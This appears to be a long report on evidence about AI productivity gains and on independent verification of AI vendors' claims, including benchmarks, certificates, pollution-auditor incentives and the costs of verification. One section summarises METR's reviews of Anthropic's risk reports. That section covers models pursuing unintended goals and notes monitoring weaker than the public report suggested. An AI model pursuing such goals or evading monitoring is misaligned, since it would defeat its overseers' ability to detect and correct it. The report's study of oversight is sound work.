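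Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then added up the effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

| Measure | Chen and Stratton: companies that adopted agents | Demirer and colleagues: developers who adopted all three generations |
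|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +20% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +150% |
| Finished work | Resolved issues: no significant change, at most +12% | Releases: +30% |

The figures in the second column are much higher partly because they measure individuals who used the tool, while Chen and Stratton's figures average over everyone at a company, including engineers who rarely opened it. The second column's figures also come mostly from public projects. In both studies, the gain is smallest for the work that reaches users.

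Users can be a bottleneck too. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps overall since mid-2025. But people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The data don't show which, but a software company would earn little extra in either case.

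### A company that doubled its pull requests

A company can also get past a bottleneck by checking less. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports, from the company's records, that active developers went from submitting 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell whether AI had caused it.

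The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues had no data on defects or the cost of maintaining the code, and the company would still have met its target if the AI reviewers were missing faults that will surface in two years.

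The gains were also uneven. The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may be partly a result of high output, so this doesn't prove that light users would gain by using AI more. After adopting AI, developers submitted 12% more pull requests in code repositories created before 2022 and 44% more in newer ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

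Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request. That is very cheap if the code is valuable, but the study measured only how much code the company produced and didn't measure what the company earned from it.

### What executives report

Researchers can also ask the people who see a company's accounts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) and *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) both report large surveys of this kind from the end of 2025, and their results seem to disagree.

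| | Yotzov and colleagues | Baslandze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 734 financial executives in the US |
| Question | AI's effect on sales per employee | AI's effect on output per worker |
| Past effect | 89% reported none over three years | Average gain of 1.8% in 2025 |
| Expected effect | 1.4% over the next three years | 3.0% in 2026 |

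The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Baslandze and colleagues' appendix shows that the median reported gain in 2025 was zero, and an average can be positive even if most companies gain nothing. The executives also chose from ranges, and the researchers counted "1 to 5%" as 3%, so a 1% gain was counted as 3%. The length of the period can't explain the difference, since AI should have had more effect over three years than over one.

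The wording probably matters most. An executive who hears "output per worker" may think of how quickly the finance team now writes its reports, whereas sales per employee comes from the accounts. Baslandze and colleagues could check this because they had also asked how AI had affected revenue and employment. Subtracting the effect on employment from the effect on revenue gives an average gain in sales per employee of only 0.6%. By this measure, at least three-quarters of the companies had no gain, which is much closer to the nine in ten that Yotzov and colleagues reported.

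Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between 1.8% and 0.6% probably exists because companies are still learning and the revenue will come later. They note that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to those implied by their revenue and staffing forecasts for 2026. But both figures come from the same executives, who may instead be overestimating AI's help, as the developers in METR's study did.

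Executives, like clerks, can't observe how their company would have done without AI. Their answers are good evidence that large, obvious gains were rare by the end of 2025, but they can't be used to distinguish a gain of half a percent from none. A gain that small could still cover what a company spends on AI. The median large company in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026. For an employee who costs $30 an hour and works 1,800 hours a year, saving less than nine hours, or about 0.5% of the year, would cover that. Few executives would notice such a gain in sales per employee, which can move by several percent for other reasons.

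The surveys also cover light use of older tools. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of companies used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The answers predate most of the 2026 advances in agents.

### Small merchants and AI specialists

Some companies have had much larger gains. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese e-commerce platform that in 2024 built generative AI into the software that merchants use to run their shops. The AI writes product titles, makes images and videos, compares a shop with its competitors and helps with customer service. Merchants get a free month and then pay RMB 99 (about $14) a month.

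The researchers matched merchants that adopted the AI with similar ones that did not, and compared how their sales changed. Among merchants with annual sales below RMB 5 million (about $700,000), adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, nearly all of it from a 47.0% rise in the number of orders. The smallest merchants had the largest percentage gains, and adopters spent less staff time on each order. With a 51.6% increase, a merchant selling RMB 10,000 a month would sell RMB 5,160 more, and a 2% profit margin on those extra sales would cover the fee.

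The merchants chose whether to adopt, and matching on past records can't fully remove the resulting selection effect. Barwick and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis using instrumental variables, which are factors that lead merchants to adopt but should not otherwise affect their sales, and it confirmed the result. Adopters may also have taken customers from merchants in the comparison group. If an adopter takes 20 orders from a non-adopter, the gap between them grows by 40 while total orders stay the same. The researchers looked at whole product categories and concluded that AI had expanded the market as well as shifted sales between merchants.

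Randomised experiments on another online retail platform found smaller effects. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025) covers the introduction of generative AI into seven parts of the platform's business in 2023 and 2024, involving millions of users and products. It reports sales increases of between 0% and 16.3%, depending on how much the AI added to what the company already did. These results don't contradict those for the Chinese merchants, because each experiment tested one use of AI, while the merchants received a whole set of tools. But a buyer can be more confident that small merchants gained than that the gain was exactly 51.6%.

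*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) looked for gains at large companies. It measured each US public company's investment in AI by the share of its workers with AI skills. The main result, reported in *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026), is that companies whose share of AI workers grew faster by one standard deviation had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker between 2018 and 2024, or about one point a year. The result held after the researchers accounted for earlier productivity trends, acquisitions and the pandemic. The gains built up over several years, according to *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, from the Robert H. Smith School of Business.

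Babina and colleagues think these workers raise productivity by creating organisation capital, meaning systems, processes and knowledge that belong to the company. By their count, 58% of AI jobs involve building it, compared with 31% of other jobs. This is encouraging for a company that hires specialists to redesign its work, but less relevant to the wholesaler, which rents a finished product. Well-managed companies may also be both more productive and quicker to hire AI specialists.

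The researchers could measure these effects because they had many companies to compare. The Chinese platform also recorded exactly when each merchant used the AI and what it sold that month, and a better product page affects orders fairly directly. Babina and colleagues instead had six years of published accounts. A single buyer lacks both the other companies to compare and this kind of data.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

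In July 2025 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called Project NANDA published a preliminary report, *The GenAI Divide*, which said that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Many news stories turned this into the claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail.

The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. None of these is a random sample, and companies seldom publish what a pilot earned. If the 5% success rate refers to the 52 organisations, two or three of them succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in 52 is 2% to 16%.

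The report counted a specialised AI tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. By its figures, 60 of every 100 organisations had looked into such tools, 20 had run a pilot and 5 had succeeded. Critics pointed out that 80 of the other 95 never ran a pilot. Of the 20 that did, a quarter succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the report's figures were 50 organisations running a pilot and 40 succeeding, or 80% of those that ran one.

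Critics also noted that NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, and that the report recommends agents that learn and remember. This is a reason to want the underlying data, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The report is reasonable evidence that few organisations had successfully deployed a specialised tool by mid-2025. It can't show that the others earned nothing, because most of them had not tried and the rest may have had gains too small for anyone to mention.

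### No measured return and no return

The wholesaler would have the same trouble if it looked for the agent's effect in its accounts. Suppose its monthly profit normally varies with a standard deviation of $50,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $2,250 a month, it would need

2 × (2.8 × 50,000 / 2,250)² ≈ 7,700

months of accounts before the agent arrived and as many after it, more than 600 years each. The invoice trial could measure the time saving in a month because it compared thousands of invoices and left out everything else that affects profit.

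Timing makes the accounts even less informative. The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* points out that a return on AI takes time to show up in a company's income. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a company's measured productivity first falls because staff are learning and reorganising, then rises. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that companies may now be on the falling part of the curve. That may be right, but a vendor whose product will never pay for itself can make the same argument, so the wholesaler should decide in advance which early signs it expects and by when.

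The company can follow the saving one step at a time. The trial shows the minutes saved per invoice, timesheets show whether clerks spend fewer hours on invoices, and the payroll shows whether the company pays for fewer hours. If the minutes have fallen but the payroll has not, the finance director can ask what the clerks now do with the time and what that is worth. If they use it to pay invoices sooner, for example, the early-payment discounts are easy to count, but only those the company used to miss are a gain.

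The return on investment is then the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. If the wholesaler uses all 275 hours, its return on the monthly fee is $2,250/$6,000, or 37.5%. If connecting the agent and training the clerks cost $13,500, the wholesaler will recover that in six months. The calculation also has to include errors. If each serious error costs $400, six more a month than the clerks used to make would turn the $2,250 net gain into a loss, even if every clerk's timesheet showed the full saving.

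## What independent verification could add

The wholesaler has worked out the right payments for 500 test invoices, checks 200 payments a month and has run a month-long trial. The vendor's next customer will have to start from scratch. Independent verification, in which a body that neither sells nor buys the system checks a claim about it, could do part of this work once for all the vendor's customers.

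### What one buyer cannot do alone

Preparing an answer key for 2,000 invoices takes 167 hours at five minutes per invoice. If 300 customers each prepared one, they would spend 50,000 hours in total. A laboratory could prepare a single key and charge each customer for about half an hour's work. Public agencies already duplicate this kind of effort. More than 300 public-sector organisations use the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, and Kuehnert and colleagues point out that each has to interpret the vendors' answers for itself, with very uneven results.

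A laboratory can also study errors that are too rare for one company to measure. The wholesaler would need two and a half years to collect the 3,000 bank changes for its strictest test, but thirty companies of the same size together receive that many in a month.

Pooled failure reports help for the same reason. If the agent has a fault that affects one payment in 50,000, the wholesaler will see it about once every five months and probably put it down to bad luck. A body that collects reports from 100 such customers will see 20 cases a month and can look for what they have in common. Companies may hesitate to report embarrassing errors to anyone who could punish them. US aviation deals with this by having pilots report near misses to NASA instead of to the regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA has collected these reports since 1976 and removes the pilots' names.

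A laboratory can also keep test cases secret more easily than a buyer can. The wholesaler's test set loses much of its value once the vendor knows which invoices the agent got wrong, but a laboratory with a large stock of cases can give each vendor a fresh sample. The industry consortium MLCommons wrote about 24,000 prompts for AILuminate, its test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, and published only half of them for practice. A laboratory still has to replace its hidden cases regularly, because every test sends some of them through the vendor's servers.

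Under a confidentiality agreement, a vendor might also show a laboratory material it would not show a customer, such as its instructions to the model or its records of earlier tests. Those records could reveal that the advertised 95% was the best of ten runs, which nobody can tell from the agent's output. If the laboratory ran every vendor's product on the same cases, buyers could compare the scores.

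### Six forms of verification

Several kinds of organisation already offer some of this, and others exist mainly as proposals.

| Form | What the verifier examines | Verifier and access | Who usually pays | How long a result holds | Performance or process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarking firm, such as Vals AI | Answers to the firm's own questions | The firm's testers, with much the same access as a customer | Investors and clients, who may include vendors | Until the product changes | Performance on general tasks |
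| Industry consortium, such as MLCommons | Answers to tests that members have agreed on | Consortium staff or members, mostly from outside the model | Members, many of them vendors | Until the product changes | Performance, often on safety or speed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, risk assessments and records | A certification body, with internal documents and interviews | The vendor | Three years, with yearly visits | Process |
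| AIUC-1 certificate for agents | Safeguards, plus tests for failures such as hallucinations | An approved auditor and testers, with documents and the working agent | The vendor | One year, with new tests at least every quarter | Both |
| Health AI assurance laboratory (largely a proposal) | Predictions on patient records from several hospitals | A laboratory that can run the model on those records | Vendors or hospitals | Until the model or the patients change | Performance |
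| Licensed verification organisation (a proposal) | Whatever risks or outcomes the government names | A private body with a government licence, which sets its access | The vendor | As long as the licence allows | Depends on the licence |

Benchmarking firms come closest to testing an ordinary performance claim. They can often work without the vendor's help, unless its terms forbid them to publish the results. But some, like Vals AI, let vendors withdraw before publication. A consortium has more expertise to draw on, but its members have to agree on the tests, and they are unlikely to agree on one that would embarrass most of them.

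ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a routine for checking whether the organisation meets its own objectives. An auditor could properly certify the invoice agent's vendor even if the agent paid only 80% of invoices correctly, as long as the vendor had measured and recorded that rate and followed its procedures.

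Relying on such certificates has failed with medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received its products. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system for years, based on visits the company knew about in advance. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that such bodies had no general duty to test products or inspect without notice, but had to act on signs of trouble.

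AIUC-1 goes further because it includes tests of the agent for failures such as invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. An agent that passes is less likely to misuse the wholesaler's bank account, but the certificate does not include an estimate of how many invoices it will pay correctly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which wrote AIUC-1, also arranges insurance for certified agents. This gives the company a reason to want honest tests, though it also earns more if more vendors qualify.

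A 2023 article by Nigam Shah and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* proposed a national network of health AI assurance laboratories. Such a laboratory could have tested Epic's first sepsis model on records from ten hospitals and shown prospective buyers how widely its accuracy varied between sites. In 2024, several Republican members of Congress objected to the coalition behind the plan because its members included large technology companies, which they feared would influence tests of smaller competitors.

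Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have argued for "regulatory markets", in which licensed verification organisations would compete to check AI companies, while the government would set the goals and oversee the verifiers. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would originally have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. That would make certification valuable, but it would also give vendors a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. The bill dealt with injury and damage, so buyers would learn about accuracy only if a government added it to the goals.

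### What METR learned from Anthropic's files

Some developers have recently let outsiders examine evidence that customers never see. These reviews assess catastrophic risk rather than product quality, but a reviewer of performance claims would face many of the same problems.

In August 2026 Anthropic concluded in a risk report that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals that their developer did not intend. METR, the non-profit behind the trials with software developers, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the conclusion was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report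 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed an internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, so they could find gaps in Anthropic's argument but had no test results of their own to check it against. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

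METR got much deeper access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The private evidence again differed from the public report, in which Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

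Small differences in a number matter near a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Similarly, a vendor's claim of "less than 5% errors" could conceal an estimate of 4.9% with a wide margin of error, which would matter to a buyer whose contract sets a 5% limit.

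Outsiders still have to take much of METR's judgment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had at least secured the right to tell readers when important findings rested on redacted material. An auditor of product claims should insist on the same right, because a passing result means much less if the vendor has forbidden any description of the test.

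A review can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

A reviewer of the invoice agent would have an easier job than METR in one respect. The vendor's full claim specifies a version, a kind of invoice and a definition of success, so a laboratory could test it within weeks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies, by contrast, do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

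### What the White House accord and the EU AI Act require

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by an independent committee of its board. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

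The wholesaler would learn almost nothing about its payments from even an excellent audit under the accord. The commitments cover how a developer controls the dangers of its models, and the wholesaler's vendor, which wrote the matching rules and the approval screens, has not signed them. If the vendor rents its model from one of the six, the audit might provide some reassurance that the developer manages its models carefully. But the spring regressions in Claude Code came from ordinary product decisions that a safety auditor might never examine.

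The EU's AI Act is binding and addresses performance somewhat more directly. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring consumers' credit and deciding on public benefits. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

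Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against metrics and thresholds the provider set beforehand, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside bodies are involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products that already needed their approval.

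An employer that buys screening software in 2028 should therefore receive an accuracy figure and its metric, which is more than most of the completed FactSheets contained. The employer can write that figure into the contract. But the figure will normally come from the vendor's own test, on applicants who may be quite unlike the employer's, and no official will have repeated the test. The invoice agent is not on the high-risk list, so its vendor will not have to provide an accuracy figure or metric.

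### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor may have little reason to report bad news about a company that chose it and pays it. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants and published the results in 2013.

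The economists randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random so that the plant could not choose its own. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent technicians then did back-checks, repeating the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

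Auditors under the old system reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Back-checks put the true share at about 59%. Many of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions, probably because they expected the regulator to see the real figures.

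The economists introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Invented figures can illustrate how the changes might work for AI. Suppose a laboratory earns $40,000 a year from a vendor and expects to keep the business for five years if its reports are favourable. An honest bad report would then cost it $200,000. If a central fund assigns laboratories at random, the vendor cannot take its business elsewhere, and that cost disappears. Alternatively, vendors could still choose their laboratory, but a second laboratory would recheck one report in five. If a laboratory caught inflating a score loses an accreditation worth $2 million, each inflated report costs it $400,000 on average, twice what it stands to gain.

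Back-checks should be easier for AI than for chimneys, because a second laboratory can score the same stored outputs as the first. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so even an honestly reported reading can differ from a later one. If the first laboratory wrongly passed 5% of cases, a random recheck of 60 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one of those errors (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). To check how the first laboratory ran the agent, the second would have to repeat the test on the same frozen configuration and allow for the agent's randomness.

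Random assignment would be harder, because it requires a pool of competent auditors, and few organisations can test agents well. Central payment also needs someone with the power to collect the fees. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and in 2010 the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system similar to Gujarat's for credit ratings. The commission studied it but never introduced it. Gujarat's regulator could also penalise plants that broke the limit, while a voluntary AI scheme would have to rely on buyers to turn down products with bad results.

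The arrangements at AI developers still depend on the developer's consent. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objecting that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, that METR has only about 35 employees, and that it accepts free tokens from AI companies even though it refuses their cash. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

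Gyges goes too far in calling the arrangement a sham, since METR did publish a severe verdict on Anthropic's August report. But the arrangement's independence depends heavily on METR's restraint, and a laboratory that lived on vendors' fees would face more temptation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria that exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture, which earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, and readers of Accenture's findings would want to know how much it earns from that work.

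### Results that expire or do not fit

A certificate applies only to the version the verifier tested. If the vendor updates its agent every six weeks, a yearly test covers the current version for at most six weeks of the year. A harmful update that arrives at a random time will run for 26 weeks on average before the next yearly test, or six and a half weeks before the next quarterly one.

The laboratory can shorten this delay by testing every release. Once it has an answer key, running 1,000 stored invoices at $0.60 each costs $600. The certificate could lapse whenever the vendor released a version without submitting it. The laboratory would also need to test at unannounced times through an ordinary customer account, because the model's developer may change something without telling the vendor. Even with continuous testing, a laboratory could easily have missed the Claude Code memory bug,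 as Anthropic's own testers did. Pooled reports from customers are more useful for faults like that.

A more serious objection is that a general test may not fit the buyer's work at all. Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that hospitals should replace one-off external validation with recurring local validation, because a model that works at one hospital can fail at the next. Two of them, Shah and Michael Pencina, also signed the proposal for assurance laboratories that year. The ideas are compatible, since a laboratory can do the expensive general testing and the buyer can then run a smaller local test.

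A testing laboratory would help buyers more by reporting results for each type of case, such as PDFs and photographs, than by reporting a single score, because each buyer could weight the results by its own mix of cases. This works as long as the buyer's photographs are about as legible as the laboratory's.

The buyer can then combine the laboratory's results with its own, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

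combined estimate = (general result/V₁ + local result/V₂) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂)

V₁ is the variance of true accuracy between customers, and V₂ is the sampling variance of the local test. Suppose the laboratory has found an average accuracy of 93% across many similar companies, with a standard deviation of 3 points between them, so V₁ is 9. The wholesaler gets 92% on 50 of its own invoices, so V₂ is about 14.7. The combined estimate is 92.6%, with a margin of roughly ±4.6 points, compared with ±7.5 for the local test alone. The wholesaler would have to test about 130 invoices to get that precision from the local test alone.

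The formula assumes that the wholesaler is typical of the laboratory's group. If it got only 70% on its 50 invoices, it should conclude that its invoices or set-up are different and that the general result does not apply, rather than average that 70% with 93%.

### Cost and false confidence

Verification can favour large vendors because much of its cost is fixed. A certificate that costs $100,000 a year adds $100 per customer for a vendor with 1,000 customers, but $10,000 per customer for a start-up with ten. That is about 14% of the $72,000 a year that the wholesaler pays. If large buyers start to demand the certificate, good small vendors may have to leave the market.

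A central fund that charges vendors in proportion to their revenue could soften this, and would also keep vendors from choosing their own examiner. Buyers could pay part of the cost, since they save on testing, and could require verification only for uses where errors are expensive. A good result may also help a small vendor more than a large one that customers already know, because an unknown company has few other ways to prove that its agent is accurate.

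Independent verification could give buyers false confidence if the verifier's requirements are lax. A 2011 study by Benjamin Edelman examined privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified many websites for a fee, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were lax enough for them to qualify. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which examined applicants more strictly, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

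A lax AI certificate could attract weak vendors in the same way, and it could do further harm if clerks checked payments less carefully because the agent had passed an official test. A verifier can reduce the risk by publishing detailed results instead of a seal. For the invoice agent, these would include the version and settings tested, the kinds of invoice, the share it paid correctly, the margin of error and the most expensive mistakes. The verifier should also name the products that failed, or at least publish the failure rate, because a buyer learns very little from a certificate that 98 of 100 applicants receive.
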